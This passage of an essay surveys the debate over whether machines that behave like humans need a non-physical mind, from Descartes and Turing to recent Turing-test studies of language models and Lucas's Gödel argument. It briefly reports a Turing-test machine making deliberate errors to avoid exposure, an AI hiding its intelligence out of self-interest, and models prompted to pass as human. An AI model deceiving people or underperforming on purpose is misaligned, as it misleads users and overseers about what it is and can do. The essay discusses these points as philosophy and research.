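# Does a machine that behaves like a human need a non-physical mind to count as intelligent?

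## What the question asks

Philosophers have argued about thinking machines since the seventeenth century, and engineers have tried to build them since the middle of the twentieth. Much of the argument is about what such a machine would need inside it. Some philosophers, theologians and critics of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that no machine could behave like a human without a mind, and that a mind is not purely physical. Others accept that a machine without a mind might behave exactly like a person, but refuse to call it intelligent. Many AI researchers think only behaviour matters.

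The answer bears on a machine's moral and legal standing, not only on what we call it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, such standing in European and other traditions depends on inward states of mind as well as outward deeds. Nobody can betray something that cannot reason, or hurt something that cannot feel.

"Machine" here means something that people make. Without this restriction, if animals, including humans, are biological machines, then some machines already think and the question is settled. "Behaviour" means what a system puts out in response to what it takes in, including what it would do in situations that never arise. A recording of one side of a telephone call might happen to fit the other side perfectly, but it would play the same words even if the caller asked a different question, so it doesn't behave like a speaker in this sense.

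### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A petrol car will not start without a charged battery, so a charged battery is a necessary condition for starting. It is not a sufficient condition, because the car also needs fuel. A flat battery is sufficient to stop the car from starting, but not necessary, since an empty tank would also stop it. A condition can also be both necessary and sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Cockneys, who by the traditional definition are all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells.

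The claim that a machine needs a mind to behave like us is a claim of necessity. The obvious evidence for it, that humans have minds and behave like humans, shows at most that a mind and a working body are together enough to produce the behaviour. Observing humans can't show whether anything else could also produce it.

In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. The computer scientist John McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, called the test "one-sided" because he thought passing it was certainly sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. An intelligent machine could fail because it knew too little about people to imitate one.

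### Three claims that people run together

Call the understanding, experience or thought that supposedly lies behind behaviour an "inner mind", and leave open for now whether it is physical. "A machine needs an inner mind" can then mean any of the following:

- **Behaviour:** nothing could behave as humans do without an inner mind.
- **The word:** nothing deserves the word "intelligent" without an inner mind, however it behaves.
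- **The singularity:** machines could not go on designing ever better machines without an inner mind.

The claim about behaviour concerns what is possible in the world. The founding conjecture of AI research is also the plainest denial of that claim. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They proposed a summer's work based on this conjecture but did not argue for it.

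The claim about the word "intelligent" depends on which of two senses it has. In the behavioural sense, intelligence is the ability to do what intelligent humans do, whatever goes on inside. McCarthy gave this sense its standard wording in a mailing list now appended to the Dartmouth project proposal he wrote with colleagues. He described the AI problem as making a machine behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human ...".

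The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry complains that formulations like this one "duck the question" of whether deeds that indicate intelligence in humans also indicate it in machines. The complaint is fair, but the omission is hardly a fault in a definition meant to tell engineers what to build. McCarthy went on to answer the question directly, both in his remark about the Turing test and in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012). When his interviewer there spoke of using computers to "imitate" intelligence, McCarthy objected to the verb. He said that intelligence is the ability to do certain things, and that it makes no difference whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them.

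In the psychological sense, intelligence is that same ability when it comes from the right kind of inner process, or from real understanding. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a paper of 1981, defended a precise version. Two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and everything they would do, he argued, and yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because of a difference in the information processing that leads from input to output. (By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason, and not being cleverer than the next person.)

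On Block's view, a being can be intelligent even if its internal processes are unlike ours. He imagines meeting Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and then learning that their psychological mechanisms differ from ours throughout. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they are not intelligent. His view requires only that some kinds of process do not make a system intelligent, whatever behaviour they produce.

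The claim about the singularity depends on an idea the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

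The philosopher David Chalmers quotes Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010) and reserves the word "singularity" for this process, as this report does. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument does not depend on it.

### How the claims come apart

Someone can reject the claim about behaviour and accept the one about the word. Chalmers places Block and the philosopher John Searle here, since both argue that a simulation of a human brain might have no mind or intelligence even if it reproduced the brain's behaviour. The opposite combination is rarer but consistent. Only a fit runner can finish a marathon in under three hours, but we need only a clock to tell whether someone has. Similarly, a person might believe that only creatures with minds will ever behave like humans, yet use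 "intelligent" as McCarthy did, to describe only the performance.

Good's argument concerns only a machine's activities, not what produces them. A philosopher who would never call a machine intelligent can therefore still expect an intelligence explosion, but would want to call it something else. Chalmers argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent".

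The claims about behaviour and the singularity are more closely linked. If every part of human behaviour, including engineering, requires an inner mind, then so does an intelligence explosion, because it consists of engineering. But the claim about behaviour could be true only because some other activity requires a mind, such as consoling a friend, which plays no part in designing a processor. Machines without minds might then fail to behave like humans and still set off an explosion. Someone could also reject the claim about behaviour but accept the one about the singularity, if they think mindless imitation can match the best human designers but can't surpass them because it would have nobody left to imitate.

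### An inner mind need not be a non-physical one

People who say intelligence requires an inner mind often mean something entirely physical. Block requires a certain kind of information processing, and computers process information. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, holds that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do by following a program, but as Chalmers points out, Penrose traces this to quantum processes in the brain. These processes are physical, and nothing in Penrose's view rules out an artificial device that uses them. Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would have to handle meaning. In a passage reprinted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he allows that perhaps nothing matters more than metaphysics, and adds that whoever builds an artificial intelligence will have to "represent meaning in some physical form".

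A person can believe in something non-physical and still doubt that behaviour depends on it. Chalmers, for example, is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for the strong form, in which non-physical processes affect the brain. He also thinks human-level AI is probably achievable.

The argument from "this behaviour needs a mind" to "no machine could do it" needs several more steps than its defenders usually mention. They first have to say what the non-physical part of the mind is. Then they have to show that no physical thing could have such a mind, and that engineers could neither create the non-physical part nor reproduce its effects by other means. Chalmers says this last claim is not obvious either way.

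### Four accounts of a hurt thumb

When someone hits their thumb with a hammer, nerves fire, the brain responds, the hand jerks away, and it hurts. Other people can see the hand move and, with the right instruments, the neurons firing, but only the injured person feels the pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents this puzzle as a dilemma, because it is hard to see how a non-physical mind could move a hand, but also hard to see why anything should hurt if the mind is physical.

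*Substance dualism* is the view that minds and bodies are two different kinds of thing. René Descartes, its most famous defender, held that matter takes up space, while a mind is a mental substance, a thing that thinks and is not made of matter. *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind* (Zimmerman 2005) uses the older word "soul" and describes the doctrine as the view that every person has, or simply is, a soul. On this view, when a hammer hits someone's hand, the body sends a signal to the soul, which feels the pain and acts on the brain to pull the hand away. Descartes thought this interaction took place in the pineal gland. Even opponents grant that dualism is intuitively appealing, according to the current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

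*Property dualism* holds that there is only one kind of thing, but that it has both physical properties and mental properties that do not reduce to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* contrasts this with hurricanes. Meteorologists need their own vocabulary for hurricanes, but each hurricane is nothing more than a mass of atoms obeying ordinary laws. But property dualists say that an injured person's brain has both the property of firing in a certain pattern and the further property of hurting, which a complete physical description would leave out.

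According to *physicalism*, everything, including the mind, is either physical or depends entirely on physical things. On this view, the pain in an injured thumb is a brain state or depends entirely on one, so an atom-for-atom copy of the injured person must feel the same amount of pain.

*Functionalism* defines a mental state by its causal role. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by injury and in turn causes distress, wincing and a wish for it to stop. Neurons fill that role in humans, and if silicon filled it in a robot, the robot would be in pain. Most functionalists are physicalists, but they don't have to be, because an angel with no body could also be in pain if one of its states filled that role. Functionalism is about what makes a state a pain, whereas the other three views are about what the world contains.

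These positions have different implications for machines. Descartes's view supports the claim about behaviour, because it holds that the soul helps move the hand. Its main difficulty is causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If closure holds, the firing neurons are already enough to move the hand, and the soul has nothing to add. Some dualists accept closure and conclude that felt pain is a by-product with no effect on the body, a position called epiphenomenalism. They keep non-physical pain but can hardly argue that a machine needs it to move a hand, since they think it never moves one. A functionalist may well insist on an inner mind and still grant one to any machine with the right organisation.

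None of the four identifies pain with pain behaviour, and rightly, since the behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, and one can as easily imagine perfect pretenders who show it and feel nothing.

Block noticed that only half of this carries over to intelligence. An intelligent machine might hide its intelligence, for example if it believed that acting intelligently was not in its interest. But it is hard to see how an unintelligent machine could pretend to be intelligent perfectly and in every situation, since that would seem to take intelligence. Block went on to argue that a machine could nonetheless produce the behaviour without being intelligent. Whether he was right matters because the claim about the word requires us to imagine a perfect fake of intelligence.

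Any machine that behaves like a human, imagined or real, therefore raises four separate questions:

1. Does the behaviour require an inner mind?
2. Does the word "intelligent" require one?
3. Does a singularity require one?
4. Does the argument rest on a mental substance that nobody has defined?

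## The conversation test, from Descartes to the language models that passed it

In Part V of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes described two ways to tell a human being from a machine that looks like one: talking to it and watching how it copes with whatever happens. He was sure that any machine would fail both tests, and he took this as evidence that humans have a non-physical mind. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, can now hold a typed conversation well enough that people mistake them for human, so some part of his argument was wrong.

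### Descartes's two tests

Part V of Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* is mostly about how much a body can do on its own. Descartes supposes that God forms a human body exactly like ours, inside and out, but puts no rational soul in it. He explains that its heart would beat because drops of blood fall into its hot chambers, expand, and push the valves open and shut. He says this motion follows from the layout of the parts as necessarily as a clock's follows from its weights and wheels. He was wrong about the heart, though he accepted an English physician's discovery that the blood circulates. He found that such a body could do everything people do without thinking, but nothing that depends on thought.

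Descartes's main example of what a machine would lack was speech. He could easily imagine a machine that utters words, even words that suit what happens to it, such as asking what you want when you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it when you touch it in another. But he could not imagine a machine that arranges its words in new ways to answer whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest people can. He didn't think the difference lay in the vocal organs, because parrots can pronounce words but can't converse, while people born deaf and mute invent signs.

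The action test is broader. Descartes thought a machine might do many things as well as we do, or better, but would fail at others, which would show that it did not act from understanding. He argued that reason is "a universal instrument", useful in every situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action (as translated in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*).

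The argument for a non-physical mind then goes like this:

1. A machine acts only through the arrangement of its parts.
2. Each arrangement serves one kind of occasion, so no machine could have enough of them to talk and act sensibly in every situation.
3. Humans do talk and act sensibly in every situation, or near enough.
4. So humans do not act only through the arrangement of their parts.
5. Matter has no other way of acting, so whatever makes the difference in humans is not matter.

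Step 2 is a claim about engineering. In the translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Descartes calls it "for all practical purposes impossible" for a machine to have enough different organs. He did not say that a talking machine would be a logical contradiction, so someone could refute his claim by building one.

He says much less about the soul than about the heart. In his account, God must create the soul specially, because it could not arise from matter. But Descartes explained the heart valve by valve, and he offered nothing comparable for how a soul finds the right answer to an unexpected remark. "Universal instrument" is a name for the ability that needs explaining. (How such a soul could move a tongue is a further difficulty, which returns with Chalmers's zombie.)

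Carabantes López (2016) wrote that Descartes's forecast still held after nearly four centuries, and that AI had reproduced neither natural language nor the flexibility to deal with every type of problem.

### Turing's imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing apparently knew about Descartes's language test when he wrote *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that made conversation the standard test for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites archival evidence for this. The paper begins with the question "Can machines think?" and immediately replaces it. Turing argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, we would have to find it by something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd.

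Turing proposed a party game instead. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator who knows them only as X and Y sends them written questions to find out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, the hidden players are a human and a machine, both claim to be the human, and the interrogator has to decide which one is. The players type their answers so that the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance.

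A machine playing Turing's game is allowed to lie, and sometimes it has to. One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34,957 and 70,764. The imagined answer, after a pause of about thirty seconds, is 105,621, which is a hundred too low. Later in the paper, he explains that the machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would expose it.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. He also expected that by then educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. His friend Robin Gandy, whom Jack Copeland quotes in an introduction to the paper, said Turing meant the paper more "as propaganda" than as a deep contribution to philosophy.

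The paper nevertheless contains a good answer to step 2 of Descartes's argument, though Turing does not present it as one. A digital computer is a universal machine. Given enough memory and the right program, it can do the work of any other digital computer, so engineers need not build a new machine for each task. In Descartes's terms, it is one organ that can take on any number of arrangements. A follower of Descartes could object that somebody must still write a program for every occasion, but Turing suggested building something like a child's mind and teaching it instead.

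### Souls, sonnets and telepathy

Turing replied to nine objections. The next section covers the one from mathematical logic, but three others bear on whether behaviour needs a non-physical mind.

According to the theological objection, thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing said that theological arguments did not impress him, whatever they were used to support, and recalled that people had once quoted scripture against Copernicus. He also argued on theological grounds that an almighty God could give a soul to an elephant if he saw fit, and so could give one to a machine. People who built such a machine would, he said, be like parents, providing "mansions for the souls that He creates" rather than usurping God's power to create souls.

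This reply is compatible with dualism. It shows that even if all thought requires an immaterial soul, it doesn't follow that machines will never think. A dualist would also need a reason to suppose that God withholds souls from machines, and Descartes's tests would have provided one if machines had kept failing them.

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised a different objection in a 1949 lecture. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Merely signalling emotion would not be enough, because he considered that "an easy contrivance".

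Turing replied that on this view the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism. Turing allowed that it may be the most logical view to hold, but it makes conversation difficult, because A believes that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the reverse. People avoid arguing about this by adopting what he called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

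Turing suspected that Jefferson would accept the imitation game once he saw how searching it could be. In Turing's example, an interrogator asks a machine why the first line of its sonnet has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan. The interrogator points out that "a winter's day" would, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers "an easy contrivance".

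We have more reason to extend the polite convention to other people than to a computer, because each of us knows that our own thinking goes with a human brain, and other people have brains much like ours. Turing could answer that people credited each other with thought because of how others talked and behaved, long before they knew what brains do. That is true, but they could also see that the others were creatures like themselves. The convention therefore shows that we rely on behaviour when we judge other minds, but it is harder to settle whether behaviour alone would be enough. Turing said there was a mystery about consciousness, but that we need not solve it to answer his question.

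The oddest objection is telepathy. Turing thought the statistical evidence for it "overwhelming" and worried about how it would affect the game. Suppose the human player is a good telepath and the interrogator asks both players to name the suit of a hidden card. Over 400 cards, guessing would give about 100 correct answers. If the machine gets 104 and the human gets 130, the interrogator can tell them apart. Turing also feared that an interrogator with psychic powers might influence the machine's random number generator. His remedy was to put the players in a "telepathy-proof room", according to the summary in *Alan Turing's Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2011).

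Few scientists today accept the evidence for telepathy that Turing cited, but his reasoning was sounder than his example. He took an ability that seemed to conflict with known physics, worked out how it would affect behaviour, and explained how an interrogator could measure the effect. People who hold that human behaviour needs a non-physical mind seldom specify a difference that could be tested this way.

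### Language models take the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, had already run simpler versions of the game, in which a judge talked to one partner and decided whether it was human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best instructions, while real people passed in 66%. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) later reported a 54% pass rate for GPT-4 in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. A judge in such a test can't compare the machine directly with a person, and may call everybody human.

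*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, March 2025) reports results from the three-party game. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a longer experiment. In earlier three-party tests, judges had correctly identified older language models as machines more than 90% of the time.

The main experiment had 126 psychology undergraduates and, in a separate run, 158 people recruited online. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows, one with a person and one with a machine, and had up to five minutes before deciding which was the human. Nobody could send more than 300 characters at once, and the software delayed the machines' replies so that their speed would not reveal them. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with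 a median of eight messages each.

They tested three language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 from Meta. As a check, they added ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. They told each language model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some recent news and details of the game. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama a *persona prompt*, an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

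The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human:

| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

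Interrogators who can't tell the human from the machine should choose the machine about half the time, but so would interrogators who weren't trying. The study included ELIZA to check for this. Interrogators picked the real human in 77% of the games against ELIZA, so they were paying attention. They did so in only 27% of the games against GPT-4.5 with its persona. GPT-4o never received the persona, so its low score does not show that it was the weaker model.

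Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, so strictly speaking it was not indistinguishable from a person. They noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain this by arguing that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to match their idea of an AI. ELIZA's wins fit this explanation, since some interrogators chose it because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

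The persona made a large difference, so the models may have won through a stylistic trick. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they most often cited how a witness wrote when explaining their verdicts. Jones and Bergen answer that tricks alone can't win a direct contest, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person in the other window. This is only partly convincing, since nobody had coached the real person. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

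The persona hardly matters for Descartes's test, though. His test was whether a machine can give a fitting answer to whatever someone says to it, and a stiff or over-polite answer can still be fitting. Turing's test also requires the machine to sound like a person in a chat window. A model that fails Turing's test because it writes like an assistant may already have done what Descartes thought no machine could do.

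### Longer games, other languages and voices

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran the game again with fifteen minutes. They recruited 205 people online, who played 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. GPT-5's lead over the humans was only marginally significant, but the extra time did not help interrogators identify the human.

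*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in Finland, where the language and culture were expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, and in the other 3 they couldn't decide. The model met the criterion for passing set in advance. With so few games, however, the result is also compatible with judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time over a longer series.

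Machines have done worse in other settings. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports an experiment in which people and AI agents talked in group chats and then tried to pick out the humans. People could still identify the agents with high confidence, whichever model was behind them. But the agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as the humans', which is easy to notice and probably easy to fix. Jones and Bergen's limit of 300 characters would have hidden much of that difference.

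Speech is harder for machines to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of systems that listen and talk, human judges classified dialogues correctly 73% of the time, and 84% of the time when the dialogue was between a human and a machine. Turing excluded the voice from his test because he wanted to separate a person's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. The machines' failures in speech therefore count against the claim that they behave just like humans, but do little to support Descartes's argument, since he had already granted that a machine could produce the sounds of words.

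Jones and Bergen's interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. The researchers could not tell whether these tactics worked in themselves or whether the better interrogators happened to use them. Nobody has yet reported the same game with trained experts, prize money and several hours of play, all of which might favour the interrogator. Machines have still done more than Descartes expected. They have shown that they can converse like a human, in writing, for a quarter of an hour with a member of the public, when someone has told them what sort of human to be.

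### Does passing show intelligence?

Turing intended the test to settle the matter, but many researchers no longer think passing it does. According to *RogueAI* (2026), a paper on detecting deception by AI, language models routinely pass in casual settings, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence "in any robust sense". Fluent text used to be a scarce signal of thought, but it is now common. There is also evidence that imitation is a separate skill. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 short tests with 37 AI systems and found that a system's success at passing for human had little relation to its scores on standard measures of performance.

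In contrast, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, argues that it does. Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) say we should judge machines as we judge each other. (One of the colleagues is the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Bergen of the Turing test experiments.) They point out that we don't require perfection of people before calling them intelligent, and that current systems show both breadth and depth across many fields. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), and they argue that Turing would have agreed.

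The case is reasonable in the behavioural sense of "intelligent", and the dispute is over how much a system must be able to do and how reliably. Critics raise several complaints, not all of them about behaviour.

The blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) reproduces three objections by the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro to the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. First, people who make this claim have changed the definition of AGI from robust and reliable performance to good scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Second, good scores do not show that a system can handle something new. Third, the same output can come from "totally different epistemic pipelines", meaning different ways of arriving at what one says. Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro develop the case at length in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*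 and accuse their opponents of confusing ever better approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself.

Further testing can decide the first two complaints. The one about novelty is already weaker, because even the related preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* mentions in its abstract that language models have produced correct solutions to open problems in mathematics. Open problems have no answer key to copy from. The critics' complaint about reliability is stronger, since a person who reasons well one day usually reasons well the next. Testing cannot answer the complaint about pipelines, because it would apply even to a machine that behaved flawlessly. That complaint concerns intelligence in the psychological sense, and the argument for it is Block's.

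In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people with language models by their outputs. Chen and colleagues make this comparison by treating both as black boxes. Vannacci says only the human mind is a black box, because engineers built the models and know their operating principle, the "statistical optimization of token prediction" (a token is a word or a piece of one). He argues that this principle already explains what the models do, so we need not credit them with understanding. He does not rule out artificial general intelligence, but to establish it he would want evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

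Vannacci is right that we know things about the models that we don't know about ourselves, and this is a fair reply to anyone who relies on the polite convention. His condition is much harder to defend. A machine does what its mechanism makes it do, so no machine whose mechanism we know could meet the condition, however well it behaved. Humans would fail too if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Vannacci does not mention a soul, but it is hard to think of anything that could meet his condition except a cause from outside the mechanism. "Token prediction" describes the task on which engineers trained the network. It explains little about how the network composes a reply, just as "natural selection" explains little about how a brain does long division.

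In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the *Nature* comment to functionalism, which he regards as a theory about what behaviour shows. But the causal roles that matter to functionalists include how inner states affect each other, and two systems could talk alike while differing in those effects. A functionalist can therefore doubt that a chatbot thinks. Someone who uses "intelligent" as McCarthy did can accept Chen and colleagues' conclusion without holding any theory of the mind.

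The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the comment for moving from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were obviously the same, and doubts that the question is a good one. This criticism has some merit, because people have used "AGI" for everything from human-like flexibility to the ability to do most paid work, and a system could easily have one without the other.

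### What is left of Descartes's argument

For conversation, step 2 is false. Machines made entirely of matter have given fitting answers to strangers who were trying to catch them out. Descartes was also wrong about why they would fail. A language model does not have one part for small talk, another for sonnets and another for insults. The same network handles all of them, and it can answer remarks that its makers never foresaw. (Whether a machine could also pass on stored answers alone is the subject of Block's lookup table.)

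Language models that pass the conversation test undermine Descartes's argument from speech. If fitting answers prove that a speaker has a rational soul, then these models have one, which nobody who uses the argument wants to say. Otherwise, humans' fitting answers are no evidence that humans have souls. This does not refute substance dualism, because Descartes had other arguments for the soul that chatbots don't affect, such as that he could doubt whether he had a body but not whether he was thinking.

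A defender of Descartes might appeal to the action test, which *The Cartesian Test for Automatism* interprets as a test of common sense, stronger than Turing's. It does cover more, since Jones and Bergen's models never had to carry a tray through a crowded room or notice that a guest was about to faint. But Descartes predicted that machines would fail in action for the same reason he predicted they would fail in speech, which was that no machine could have enough arrangements of its parts. A physical network has now proved flexible enough for conversation, so anyone who still expects machines to fail the action test needs a new reason.

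A more interesting reply is that the models did not pass the test alone. They learned to talk from text that people wrote, and people then trained them further with feedback. On this view, the conversation did require millions of human minds, and the machine only passes on what it learned from them.

The defender is right that these models could not have held a conversation without human writing, and their success does not show that conversation could arise in a world that had never contained a mind. But Descartes's claim was about what an arrangement of matter can do, wherever the arrangement comes from. He meant his tests to expose even a machine made by God. If a machine designed by an infinite mind could not hold a conversation, it is hard to see how training on web pages could make one succeed. The defender has replaced Descartes's claim with a much weaker one, that a machine that converses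 must have minds somewhere in its past, which a machine with no mind of its own can satisfy.

People borrow their language too. A child builds nearly everything she says from words and phrases that others used first, yet we still think that she is the one talking. The defender will probably reply that the child understands what she has borrowed and the machine does not. That may be so, and it would be a reason not to call the machine intelligent, but the objection is now about understanding rather than behaviour. It also doesn't require a soul, since understanding might be entirely physical.

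The reply is stronger when the subject is a singularity. Machines could learn to chat from human conversations, but an intelligence explosion would require them to discover things that no person had written down. Fifteen minutes of small talk can't show whether they can do that. Mathematics is a better test, because mathematicians can check a new proof regardless of who or what produced it.

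## The machine mathematician: Gödel, Lucas and Penrose

Descartes thought it practically impossible to build a machine that could talk like a person, so a working machine would prove him wrong. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas wanted an argument that no engineer could overturn. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that a theorem of mathematical logic proves "that minds cannot be explained as machines". This is probably the most exact argument anyone has given that human thought exceeds any machine, so critics can point to the step that fails.

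### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms and a set of rules for deriving statements from them. A mechanical procedure must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules, so checking a proof takes no insight. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation.

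Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it holds that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. Each condition is necessary. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it is complete. A system that can add but not multiply is too weak for the theorem to apply, and one such system is complete. If a formal system's axioms didn't have to be mechanically checkable, we could get a complete system by declaring every truth of arithmetic an axiom.

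Gödel's proof shows how to build, for any suitable system F, a particular sentence G that F cannot prove:

1. Give each symbol of F's language a number, and then code every formula and every proof as a single number. (Computers store text in much the same way.)
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" is a relation between numbers, and F can express it in its own arithmetic. F can therefore also express "no number is the code of a proof of the formula with code y".
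3. By a technique called diagonalization, construct a sentence G for which F proves the following: G holds if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G in F.

Now suppose that F proves G. Then some number is the code of that proof, and F can confirm this by arithmetic, so F proves that G has a proof. But F also proves that G holds only if it has no proof. F therefore proves that G is false as well as true, and is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G holds exactly when it has no proof in F, G is true. (Showing that F cannot prove G false either takes a slightly stronger assumption. The logician J. Barkley Rosser found a way round it in 1936, using a different sentence.)

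The theorem concerns proof in one particular system, although people sometimes describe G as a truth that nobody can prove. Another system can prove G, for example by taking it as an extra axiom. That larger system has a Gödel sentence of its own.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas applies the theorem to minds as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and starts from a definite number of assumptions. We could write these down as rules and axioms, so whatever the machine can produce as true corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
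2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence G that it can't produce as true.
3. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So a human mind can do something that this machine can't, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
5. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

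Lucas argues that adding G to the machine's axioms doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Giving the machine a procedure for constructing Gödel sentences and adding them for ever doesn't solve it either. A finite rule would still describe the whole procedure, so the enlarged system would have a Gödel sentence too. The same applies if the machine makes some of its choices at random, provided that it only chooses between valid steps.

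Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, moves first by naming a machine, and Lucas then finds something it cannot do. He accepts that a machine could imitate any given piece of human behaviour, and denies only that one machine could imitate all of it. These two claims are consistent, just as every number has a number greater than it but no number is greater than all the others.

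Turing had considered this kind of objection in 1950. He replied that people also give wrong answers, and that someone who catches out one machine has scored a "petty triumph" over only that machine, not over all machines at once. Lucas quotes this reply and says it misses the point. He is trying to show that minds are different from machines, not that they are better, and a single reliable difference is enough to show that, however trivial it is.

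Lucas is right about that, but he underestimated how much Turing's remark about human error weakens his argument. Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. If people contradict themselves, an accurate machine model of a person would be inconsistent too, so the theorem would not limit what the machine could assert.

### The missing premise

Lucas's argument goes wrong at step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if F is consistent*, then G is true. The logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought* that F can also prove this conditional, so the machine can follow Gödel's argument exactly as far as we can. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if F is consistent, the machine cannot prove that it is. To do better than the machine, we would have to know that F is consistent.

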